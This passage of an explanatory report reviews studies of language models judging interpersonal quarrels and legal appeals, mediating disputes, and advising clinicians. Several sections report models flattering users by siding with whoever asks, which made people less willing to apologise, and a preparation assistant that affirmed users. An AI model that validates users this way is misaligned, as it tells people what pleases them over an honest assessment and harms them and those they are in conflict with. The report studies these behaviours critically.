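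*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on 1,000 of the pairs, using both developer interfaces and public apps. The table shows how often a model cleared both people.

| Company | Tested in 2025, developer interface | Tested in 2026, developer interface | Tested in 2026, public app |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22% (GPT-5) | 20% (ChatGPT-5.3) | 45% |
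| Anthropic | 15% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 22% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 38% |
| Google | 15% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 11% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 65% (DeepSeek-V3) | 82% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 43% |

The newer models were not clearly better than the older ones, though stronger models than any of these have since come out. Three of the four were much more sycophantic in the app, which is where someone like Nina would ask. Klem and Peters suspect this is because companies instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, but their study can't confirm it, and DeepSeek's app was less sycophantic.

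The apps were also consistent. For 91% of the pairs, they cleared both people in all three runs or in none, so repeating the question would rarely expose the problem.

One weakness of these scores is that a model can do well by being harsh. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which used an earlier version of the benchmark, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of the posters whom voters had blamed, but also blamed 47% of those whom voters had cleared. GPT-4o cleared 52% of the posters whom voters had blamed and blamed only 5% of those they had cleared. A model that blames people as readily as Gemini did will rarely clear both sides of a quarrel, so its low score may reflect harshness as much as fairness.

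The rewritten stories also change more than the point of view. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, it was a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. Someone who read only her version might reasonably decide she did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues argue that humans would endorse only one side, but the Reddit voters never saw the rewritten versions. Real people also tell stories that flatter themselves, so the test is realistic, but it may measure how readily a model accepts a one-sided account as well as its tendency to please the user.

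One of their own results points to gullibility. When they rewrote the accounts in the third person, so that the user was no longer the person being judged, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, compared with 40% before. Llama-3.3-70B's score did not fall. But GPT-4o validated both people's feelings in only 29% of pairs, down from 69%. The verdict therefore seems to depend mostly on the story, even if the soothing tone depends on who is asking, so a chatbot that stopped flattering Nina might still agree with her.

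Reasoning models may do better. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, although that is only one model. A chatbot's memory of its user could also matter. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that their replies were more emotionally aligned with users when the models knew more about them. The effect of this knowledge on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role the model was playing.

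### The wording of the question and the partners' genders

A verdict can also depend on how the user phrases the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas, including everyday ones adapted from Reddit. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of them, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might say no to a user who asks whether she should move out, and also say no if she asks whether she should stay. The researchers compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

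A model that tends to answer "no" can look sycophantic, because people on the Reddit forum ask whether they are in the wrong and hope to hear "no". In the ELEPHANT test, the model chooses between two labels rather than answering yes or no, but "not at fault" is close enough to "no" that the same bias might inflate the sycophancy scores.

The partners' genders can also affect whom a model sides with. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Levy, Adler and colleagues, 2024) varied the names in written relationship conflicts and asked models which partner was right. The models favoured women most, then people with gender-neutral names, then men. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

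Real posts show a similar pattern. Among posters whom the voters had blamed, Cheng and colleagues found that models wrongly cleared those who mentioned a husband or boyfriend more often than those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. Most people with husbands are women, so the models may again be favouring women. But nobody swapped the genders in these posts, and people may post about different kinds of quarrel with husbands than with wives. The voters leaned the same way, but less strongly than the models. In the triage tests described earlier, by contrast, several models leaned against women.

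### What a favourable verdict does to the quarrel

People who are told they were right in a quarrel can become less willing to make up with the other person. The study that produced the 51% figure also included three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which voters had blamed the narrator, then read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

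On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined quarrels and by 1.0 in the real ones. Willingness to apologise or make amends fell by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points, in the same order. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not weaken these effects. People also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the AI again, which gives companies little reason to change them.

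The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read attempts at neutrality as agreement. So some of the gap may have arisen because critical replies made people more willing to apologise, rather than because flattering ones made them less willing. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some of those who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also mostly measured people's intentions rather than their actions. But they assigned the replies at random, so the replies must have caused the gap.

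One possible explanation is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person might see things. If this is why they did harm, a chatbot could help Nina a little just by asking her how Tom would tell the story.

### Judging when neither party is the user

An appeal court hears both sides, and a model acting as the judge has no user in the dispute to please. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A tribunal had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes, and the appeal depended on whether the law required his help to be aimed specifically at those crimes.

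The case came in four versions. The precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal question, supported either the conviction or the appeal. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later attitude was not supposed to affect the answer to the legal question.

When precedent supported the conviction, all the human judges who read about the unsympathetic defendant upheld it, compared with 40% of those who read about the sympathetic one. GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs for the unsympathetic defendant and all 25 for the sympathetic one. Other models gave largely similar results.

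When precedent favoured overturning the conviction, GPT-4o followed it less often and still upheld the conviction in about 76% of runs. It may lean towards leaving convictions in place. A group of 91 law students, who also ignored sympathy, upheld the conviction about 60% of the time in those versions, so they followed precedent somewhat better.

The evidence about the judges is limited because only about eight of them read each version. The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so nationality may have affected their decisions. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents, and its 25 runs came from one model rather than 25 judges.

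Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more like the judges by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's good conduct after the war but dismissed it. With this instruction, precedent also stopped making a clear difference to its decisions.

### Whether ignoring sympathy is a good thing

Lawyers have long disagreed about how strictly judges should apply rules. Formalists think judges should apply them regardless of who the parties are. Legal realists observe that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences. Some people think judges should do this, because a strict rule sometimes produces a result that an experienced judge can see is unjust. The law students, who have less experience than the judges, decided more like the model, so its stricter use of rules may not make it a better judge.

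The formalists seem to have the better case. Two commanders who did the same thing should get the same answer about what the law requires, even if one is easier to like. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a defendant who lost because of it would have had nothing to challenge. A judge who thinks a rule is unjust can at least argue openly for an exception.

A quarrel between partners is different, because deciding who broke a rule is often the less important part. Tom's remorse doesn't change whether he should have asked Nina before lending the money, but it matters a great deal to whether she can trust him with their savings next year. A model that ignored his remorse might be right about the loan and still misjudge whether she can trust him.

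### Emotion and punishment

Emotion sometimes affects how models judge other people's disputes. Emotion words changed their ratings in Saim and Jiang's moral vignettes, and *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a strong link between emotion and punishment. In the study's game, one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points sees the split and can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round, to wipe out the divider's earnings. The study compared 1,159 people with thousands of simulated players run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all now old models.

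Players usually rated their feelings on a scale from −100 to 100 before deciding whether to punish. After unfair splits, the correlation between positive feeling and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people. In a second experiment, players who rated their feelings punished more than those who didn't, and this difference was larger in three of the four models than in people.

The rating becomes part of the model's input, and a rating of −80 makes punishment a more natural next step than no rating would. Similarly, when giving advice about a quarrel, a chatbot that starts by dwelling on how betrayed Nina must feel may then judge Tom more harshly than it otherwise would.

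The models were also less flexible than people. People punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. Cost generally affected their punishment less, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people in this respect. Treating every unfair split alike is consistent in a way, but people who live together usually overlook unfairness as small as a 16–14 split.

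### When models agree with one another

Different models can also agree with one another more than people do on legal questions. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time. Models with different training and prompts kept giving the same answer. High accuracy alone guarantees much of this agreement, because two models that are each right 88% of the time must agree on at least 76% of the terms, while two lawyers who are each right 59% of the time could agree on as few as 18%.

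By contrast, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, whom Arbel and Hoffman cite, argues that models' legal judgements are "highly sensitive" to the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Both findings could be right, because a missing contract term has a definite answer and a whole document of clues, while everyday quarrels and many legal questions have neither.

The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Even 60% was better than any group of people managed, but the gap suggests that models assume whatever is typical. Couples make unusual agreements too. If Nina and Tom had always let each other help family without asking, and neither thought to mention it, several chatbots might all agree that Tom should have asked first.

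## Mediating between two parties

People who compare mediation messages often prefer those written by a language model to those written by a novice, and a model may calm an argument better than a novice. But there seems to be no published test of a model mediating live between two people in a real dispute, and none that measures whether a model acting as mediator favours one side. The existing tests also used models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, that now have much stronger successors.

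A model mediator reads messages from both parties, so it has no single user to side with, unlike the chatbot that heard from Nina and Tom separately. It decides whether to step in, chooses a type of intervention, writes the message and may propose terms. At any of these steps, the model can be inconsistent or favour one party. The table shows what to check in the case of the separated parents arguing about their daughter and the flat.

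| Step | The model is consistent if | The model is impartial if |
|---|---|---|
| Read both accounts | repeat runs find the same issues in dispute | its summary stays the same when researchers swap the parents' names or the order of their messages |
| Decide whether to step in | repeat runs interrupt at the same points | an insult gets the same response whichever parent wrote it |
| Choose a type of intervention | repeat runs choose the same type | it challenges both parents' claims about equally often when they are equally doubtful |
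| Write the message | different wordings make the same point | it gives both parents' concerns similar space and respect |
| Propose terms | repeat runs propose similar terms | neither parent gives up much more of what they care about, and the weaker one does no worse than without a mediator |

A model could pass every test in the middle column and still favor one party, for example by interrupting the father at the same point in every run.

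### Swapping the names and the order

The best evidence on names and order comes from models that gave verdicts rather than mediated. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge legal cases that other models argued. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 18%, but it did not significantly favour the first or second party overall, so a check of averages alone would have missed the problem. A mediator doesn't pick a winner, but the account it reads first could still influence what it thinks the dispute is about.

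Levy and colleagues, whose models favoured women in marital disagreements, used a measure that separates gender from order. They scored each verdict −1 if the model sided with the first person named and +1 if it sided with the second. They averaged the scores, swapped the names so that the wife now did what the husband had done before, and averaged again:

bias towards women = average score with the man first − average score with the woman first

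A model that always sides with the first person named scores −1 whether that person is a man or a woman, so its gender bias is zero. GPT-4o's bias was 0.39 on a scale from −2 to 2, meaning it sided with the woman about 60% of the time. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) reported that models can explain the same misconduct differently depending on the person's gender.

The same swap would work for testing a mediator. Researchers could measure how much the proposed terms are worth to each side, instead of the verdict, and check whether the wife's share changes when she is given the husband's part in the dispute.

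### Deciding when to step in

Much of the research on this step uses KODIS, a collection of simulated disputes in which people play a buyer and a seller. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they argue about a refund, the two reviews and who should apologise.

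In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 read 1,782 of these disputes one exchange at a time and rate the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in those the parties settled. They were also higher when the parties later reported more frustration. GPT-4's ratings therefore distinguished bad arguments from mild ones, but the averages include the last messages of each dispute, when a breakdown may have been obvious.

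These ratings don't show whether GPT-4 was quicker to step in against one side. To test that, researchers could move an insult from the buyer's messages to the seller's and compare the ratings. Giving both parties an equal chance to speak is easier, because the software can make them take turns.

Repeatability could be a problem here too. In a later experiment, reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), a small model rated each moment from 1 to 10, and any rating above 7 prompted a larger model to write a message. Because the models ran at a temperature of 1, the same moment could score 7 in one run and 8 in the next. The mediator would then stay silent in the first run and speak in the second, and the rest of the conversation could go differently.

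### Choosing and writing the message

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of these steps. The researchers invented 50 disputes, over things like barking dogs and undelivered parcels, with two messages from each side. For each dispute, one of the researchers and GPT-4o separately chose up to three interventions from a Canadian government list of 13, which includes encouraging the parties to exchange information and suggesting a break. Evaluators compared the choices without knowing who had made them. They preferred GPT-4o's in 22 disputes and the researcher's in 19, and rated the two about the same in nine.

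GPT-4o's choices of intervention were equal to or better than people's in 62% of the disputes, and people's were equal to or better than GPT-4o's in 56%, so the two performed similarly. GPT-4o did better at writing messages. When it worked from the interventions that people had chosen, evaluators rated its messages as equal to or better than people's in 84% of disputes, and as better in 60%. They also rated its messages as at least as impartial in at least 80% of disputes. However, they judged impartiality from single messages, and nobody tested whether swapping the parties changed what GPT-4o wrote.

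The people in this comparison were the researchers themselves, none of whom had trained in mediation or spoke English as a first language. They sometimes misread a dispute or said who was at fault, and the evaluators marked them down for it. Nobody replied to the messages, so the study can't show whether a well-written one would have helped.

Onlookers had a similar preference in the jersey dispute. Hale and colleagues showed 106 people one message from GPT-4 and one from a novice, without saying which was which, and 71 thought GPT-4's was more likely to resolve the dispute. Participants also rated its timing and reasons somewhat higher. But onlookers may like a reasonable message that would annoy the person who lost the money.

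In a second experiment, Hale and colleagues put novice mediators into 98 live disputes between two people. The novices made little difference. The parties settled 81% of disputes when the novice stepped in and 77% when the novice stayed silent. GPT-4o then read the conversations with the novices' messages removed and marked where it would have stepped in. When the novice's timing was closer to GPT-4o's, 11% of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 29% of the rest.

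This doesn't show that acting like GPT-4o caused the better results. In a calm dispute, a novice and a model may both say nothing, which counts as a perfect match, and calm disputes tend to settle anyway. The link with timing was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). The link with the reasons for stepping in was stronger (p = 0.013) and is less open to this objection, because that analysis left out disputes in which the novice stayed silent. But in an easier dispute, the novice and the model could still be more likely to agree on a reason, and the parties more likely to settle.

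Both research teams suggest that models did well partly because they don't get tired and are more consistent. Neither team tested this, either by running the same dispute through a model several times or by comparing rested mediators with tired ones.

### A live test with one human party

Hale and Gratch came closer to real mediation by having GPT-5 mediate the jersey dispute as it happened. The 164 sellers were people, but GPT-4o always played the buyer. GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, novices mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator.

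GPT-5 seemed to calm the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 just before GPT-5 stepped in to 0.18 just after, while the novices' messages made no significant difference. Anger might fade after its peak anyway, so the researchers also checked the unmediated disputes at the points where the model would have stepped in, and found no significant fall. However, GPT-4.1 rated the emotions, and its ratings matched people's only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear or sadness.

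Calmer sellers were not clearly more willing to settle. Disputes ended without agreement 47% of the time with GPT-5, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a novice. With so few disputes in each group, chance could easily explain these differences.

GPT-5 and the novices differed most in how they handled settlement terms. GPT-5 suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. It offered specific packages, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, whereas one novice told the parties that both would have to compromise. When the two sides cared about different things, disputes mediated by GPT-5 tended to end with more total value for the parties than those mediated by novices, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056).

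A deal with more total value is not necessarily fairer. Each side divided 100 points among the issues beforehand. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund, 16 to removing the seller's review, 14 to keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 to getting an apology. The average seller gave about 39 points to refusing a refund, 30 to removing the buyer's review, 16 to keeping the seller's own review up and 15 to getting an apology. Suppose both take down their reviews, neither apologises, and they must choose between a full and a partial refund.

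| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 73 | 30 | 103 |
| Half refund | 44.5 | 49.5 | 94 |

A mediator that aimed for the highest total would recommend the full refund, which gives the buyer more than twice as much as the seller. One that aimed for balanced concessions would recommend the half refund.

Points also depend on what people say they want. A mother who just wants the dispute to end may give the flat very few points, so a settlement that gives it to the father would score well for both of them. To find out whether the weaker party had done badly, researchers would have to compare her settlement with what a court would probably have given her, or ask her a year later how it had turned out.

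Proposing terms may also make a mediator seem less neutral. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 students tried an AI mediator in a scripted disagreement. They valued it as a neutral presence that made giving way easier, but they questioned a mediator's neutrality more when it guided or challenged the team more actively.

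Models have had some success with larger groups. In a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues, people with opposing views on divisive issues preferred a model's statements of their common ground to those of trained human mediators. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* that the model also brought people's views closer together while still giving space to minority opinions. This is better evidence than the jersey disputes in one way, because the participants were real people with their own opinions. But agreeing on a statement about a public issue is easier than settling a personal dispute, such as which former partner keeps the flat.

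### What simulated parties can't show

Because real mediation is usually confidential, some researchers have models play the parties as well. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system called AgentMediation and ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 Chinese civil disputes. The parties stated their claims, the mediator proposed a solution, and they bargained over it for up to five rounds.

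By default, all parties accepted the final terms in 82% of cases. This fell to 29% when the researchers told one party to compete, and to 11% when they told every party to compete. When every party put the others' interests first, 97% of cases settled, but the parties were slightly less satisfied than by default (53 out of 100, compared with 55). If a service judged its mediator by how many cases settled, it would count a case as a success even when a parent had given in.

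These patterns fit established theories of conflict, but this agreement is weak evidence about how people behave. A model told to compete will act out what it has learned about competitive people, perhaps partly from texts about those same theories. The simulated parties also had no money or children at stake and no one at home to fear. DeepSeek-V3 played the mediator and the parties and rated the outcomes, so it could have made the same mistake in all three roles.

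Chen and colleagues also compared 20 simulated mediations with versions by legal experts, who had to reconstruct the mediations because the court database leaves them out. Other experts found the two versions about equally good on most points. They preferred the simulated mediator's first proposal in ten cases and the legal experts' in two. On awareness of fairness, they preferred the legal experts' version in five cases and the simulated one in two.

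Active mediation does not always help in simulations. *ProMediate* (2025), which simulated negotiations among several parties, found that a socially skilled model mediator did not reliably increase agreement. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had models step into 737 hostile Reddit threads and simulated the users' replies. The simulated users became less abusive but hardly less argumentative. A model judge gave each of the 12 mediators an average score between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10, a narrow range that gives little indication of which would help real people.

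### Objections from mediation practice

Mediators might not want a party to calm down quickly. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely, because their emotions can show what matters to them. If the mother gets angry whenever the father mentions his savings, she may suspect that he is hiding money. A model that soothed her and moved on to a trade-off would improve her emotion score but might leave her with an unfair settlement.

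Confidentiality is another difficulty, because mediators often speak to each side in private. A model that reads both sides' private messages can find trades that neither would see, but its proposals can also reveal what they said in confidence. Suppose the mother says privately that she would accept 40% of the value of the flat, and the model then proposes exactly 40%. The father may guess that the number came from her. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the mediator could see both sides' priorities, but the experiment measured how much value the deals created, not how much the mediator's messages revealed. Keeping the private conversations separate would protect the parties but make good trades harder to find.

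Unequal power is harder to deal with. The father, who always handled the money, might send long, organised messages full of figures, while the mother replies "fine, whatever you think". A model could give both parents equal chances to speak and treat them politely, yet still base the settlement on his figures. If he controls or frightens her, she may not be agreeing freely, so family mediators in Australia must check for this first. A model that sees only text can't tell whether he is sitting next to her while she types. None of these experiments seems to have included a dispute that the mediator should have refused.

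Equal treatment can be unfair when one party is in the right. In one of Levy and colleagues' scenarios, a spouse comes home drunk and wants sex, and the other does not. It would be terrible for a mediator to look for a compromise. In a milder example from *Robots in the Middle*, somebody refuses to delete a picture of another person from social media and makes fun of them for asking. The human-written message said that keeping the picture online without consent was illegal. GPT-4o's message suggested posting a different picture that both of them found funny, and the evaluator preferred it. GPT-4o's message was more like a mediator's, but it didn't tell the person in the picture that they might not have to bargain.

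Impartiality therefore sometimes requires treating the parties differently. A good mediator might give the mother more time, or explain the finances to her before the talks continue. A swap test can allow for this by checking whether the model gives the father the same help when the mother is the one who handled the money.

### Cost, access and work as an assistant

For many disputes, the realistic alternative to a model is no mediator, because, as Tan and colleagues point out, hiring one makes sense only when the dispute is worth more than the fee. Even people who do get a mediator may get little preparation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, in which 34% skipped substantive conversations with the parties before the first session in civil cases and 61% in family cases. Cost is a good argument for letting a model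 help with a quarrel over a jersey, but a weaker one for letting it help the separated parents, because a bad settlement about a child can be worse than no settlement.

Some people may also prefer a machine mediator. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review studies in which people valued algorithms in legal settings for their consistency and impartiality, and valued humans for their empathy and giving them a chance to be heard. Much of this research predates today's models. It also measured people's beliefs about algorithms, and people could trust a model mediator to be impartial without anyone having tested whether it is.

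A more cautious plan is to have the model assist a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus tested a system built on GPT-4o that talks to one party before mediation and writes a report for the mediator. Their study seems to be the only published comparison of AI with professional mediators, and it covers only the preparation for mediation. Twenty students talked to the system and 18 to a professional, each for eight to ten minutes, about an invented dispute with two housemates over chores, guests and quiet hours.

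The students' trust in the mediator and their confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups, and the system's estimates of their preferences had 36% less error than the professionals'. The system affirmed what students said in 37% of its messages, about twice as often as the professionals did. After talking to the system, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important on average than before, while those who spoke to a professional rated them as less important. If that difference is real, the system may have made its students less willing to give way. Sycophancy is again a problem when one party is prepared alone, because the other housemates are not there to object.

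Stricter instructions reduced the share of affirming messages to 17% in a new group of 22 students. None of the students in either experiment went on to negotiate, so nobody knows whether the preparation would have helped. A human mediator who relied on the system's report could also start the session with a wrong idea of what a party wants.

Another way to assist is to coach the parties without judging between them. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, partly because couples who see a chatbot as a referee may compete over who is right. The software stops a hostile message before it goes out and suggests a gentler wording. In staged arguments about real disagreements, people reported communicating better with its more detailed advice than without it.

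Seven couples, too few for a statistical test, then used the software in real arguments over four weeks. Some people said that during a real argument they had no patience for the long, friendly advice that had worked best in the staged ones, and preferred a short, neutral prompt. The researchers had kept the most threatening topics out of the staged arguments, and couples could use another app for any real conflict they considered too private, so the worst arguments are probably missing from the results.

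## How people use the advice they receive

People follow much of the advice language models give them, including bad advice. Clinicians catch some of a model's errors, but they are unlikely to notice a bias against one group, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own.

When a model suggests a code for Alex, the clinician can accept it, reject it or choose something in between. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people who do this also discount information that contradicts the suggestion.

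If a person gives the model's answer a weight of w and their own answer a weight of 1 − w, then

final bias = (1 − w) × person's bias + w × model's bias

On average, the 15 chatbots described earlier rated psychiatric cases 0.47 levels too urgent. An unbiased clinician who moved a third of the way towards their answers would rate cases about 0.16 levels too urgent on average, but the clinician's own random errors would shrink by a third. If those errors initially had a standard deviation of 0.43 levels, the rough estimate used earlier, and were independent of the chatbots' errors, the clinician's mean squared error would fall from 0.18 to about 0.14. So biased advice can make judgements more accurate overall even though it shifts them all in one direction.

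### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested biased advice on 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers varied his race and religion at random, so the same emergency could involve a white man for one participant and a Black man for another.

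One group of participants got no advice, and the others got suggestions from GPT-2, a language model that was already old. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men, and another to treat these men the same as other people. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag only if the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

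The table shows the odds that participants called the police for Black men compared with white men, and for Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Lay people, Black men | Lay people, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
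| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the differences in the middle row were statistically significant. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of Black men in the same situation. Clinical experience did not clearly reduce this disparity.

The flag may have worked mainly because people paid less attention to it, so it may not be as easy a solution as it looks. A recommendation from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician did so by 2.8, while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect. With the unbiased model, a recommendation multiplied the odds by 2.7 and a flag by only 1.6, so flagging also weakened the effect of good advice. In MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam explains that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a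 description lets people interpret the situation themselves.

Each group had only about 80 to 100 clinicians, so the experiment could have missed a smaller bias passed on by the flags. The summaries also stated the man's race explicitly, which may have made participants more guarded. On a real call, a name or an accent might trigger prejudices that this experiment did not detect.

*Owning Decisions* argues that even descriptive systems can favour some goals and values over others. For instance, a system that flags violence but not fear directs a crisis worker's attention to the danger a man poses rather than the danger he is in.

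### Learning a bias from a model

Advice can also change the judgements people make without looking at it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model, not a language model, on those answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time.

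The model amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a picture gives little clue to how people will judge it, the safest prediction is the more common answer. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained another model on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", and it called every set sad. When the labels were accurate but had the same slight lean towards "sad", the model's bias stayed at 3%. Training a model on inconsistent human judgements can therefore turn a slight bias into a strong, consistent one.

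A new group of 50 people then judged faces with the biased model as an adviser. They gave an answer, saw the model's, and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched 33% of the time, compared with 11% for people with a human adviser. The answers they gave before seeing the model's also drifted, from 50% "sad" before they started working with it to 61% in the last part of the experiment. People with human advisers showed no clear drift. The drift was smaller when the researchers presented the model as a person, so part of the effect came from labelling the adviser as an AI.

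In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs: one that was always correct, one that was about 25 points too high, and one that was correct on average but made large random errors. The biased and noisy programs had the same average size of error, yet only the biased one shifted people's estimates, by about 2 points. Participants gave their estimates before seeing the program's, so they weren't copying. They also thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

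A less noisy adviser teaches a bias more effectively because its pattern is easier to detect. After n cases, a learner's uncertainty about an adviser's average lean is roughly

noise / √n

Suppose two advisers both rate cases 0.47 of a level too urgent on average, but one has noise of 0.1 and the other 0.6. After four cases, the uncertainty in the estimated bias is 0.05 for the steadier adviser and 0.3 for the noisier one. Estimating the noisier adviser's bias as precisely would take 144 cases. The consistency that people value in models therefore makes the models' biases easier to absorb. It should also make those biases easier to correct, but only for someone who finds out the right answers, and a crisis worker may never learn what happened to a caller.

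The shift in the dots experiment was small compared with the program's 25-point error. But when another 50 people worked only with the biased program, the shift averaged 5 points and kept growing. People also have little to base a judgement on when they see a face for half a second. A triage nurse with years of experience might pick up less of a model's bias, or might pick up more after using the model every day for a year.

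### Whether advice makes clinicians agree

Advice from a model seems to reduce differences between clinicians, mostly by helping the weaker ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases. The blood specialists did better at first, but after everyone saw a model's suggestions, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. Each group had only seven physicians, so moderate differences could have remained undetected.

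Advice helps clinicians much less on cases that the model also gets wrong. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared two groups of physicians with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. Before the physicians had the model's help, only the model was right on 13 cases, and with its help that number fell to four. But the number of cases that the model and most physicians in both groups got wrong fell only from four to three.

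The closest evidence from psychiatry is a simulation. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians watched three staged psychiatric interviews and rated 100 symptoms and signs. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings. Letting a language model settle these disagreements would have been more accurate than picking one clinician's rating at random. The model probably helped because it made different mistakes. Clinicians tended to report symptoms that the expert panel did not, while models more often answered that they couldn't tell. But no clinician saw the model's ratings, so the study doesn't show whether they would have accepted them.

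### How often clinicians catch errors

People trained to question AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered suggestions. The other half could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the advice was optional and about 70% chose to use it.

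Advice can still do more good than harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The result depends on how often each side is right when the other is wrong, and on what the person then does:

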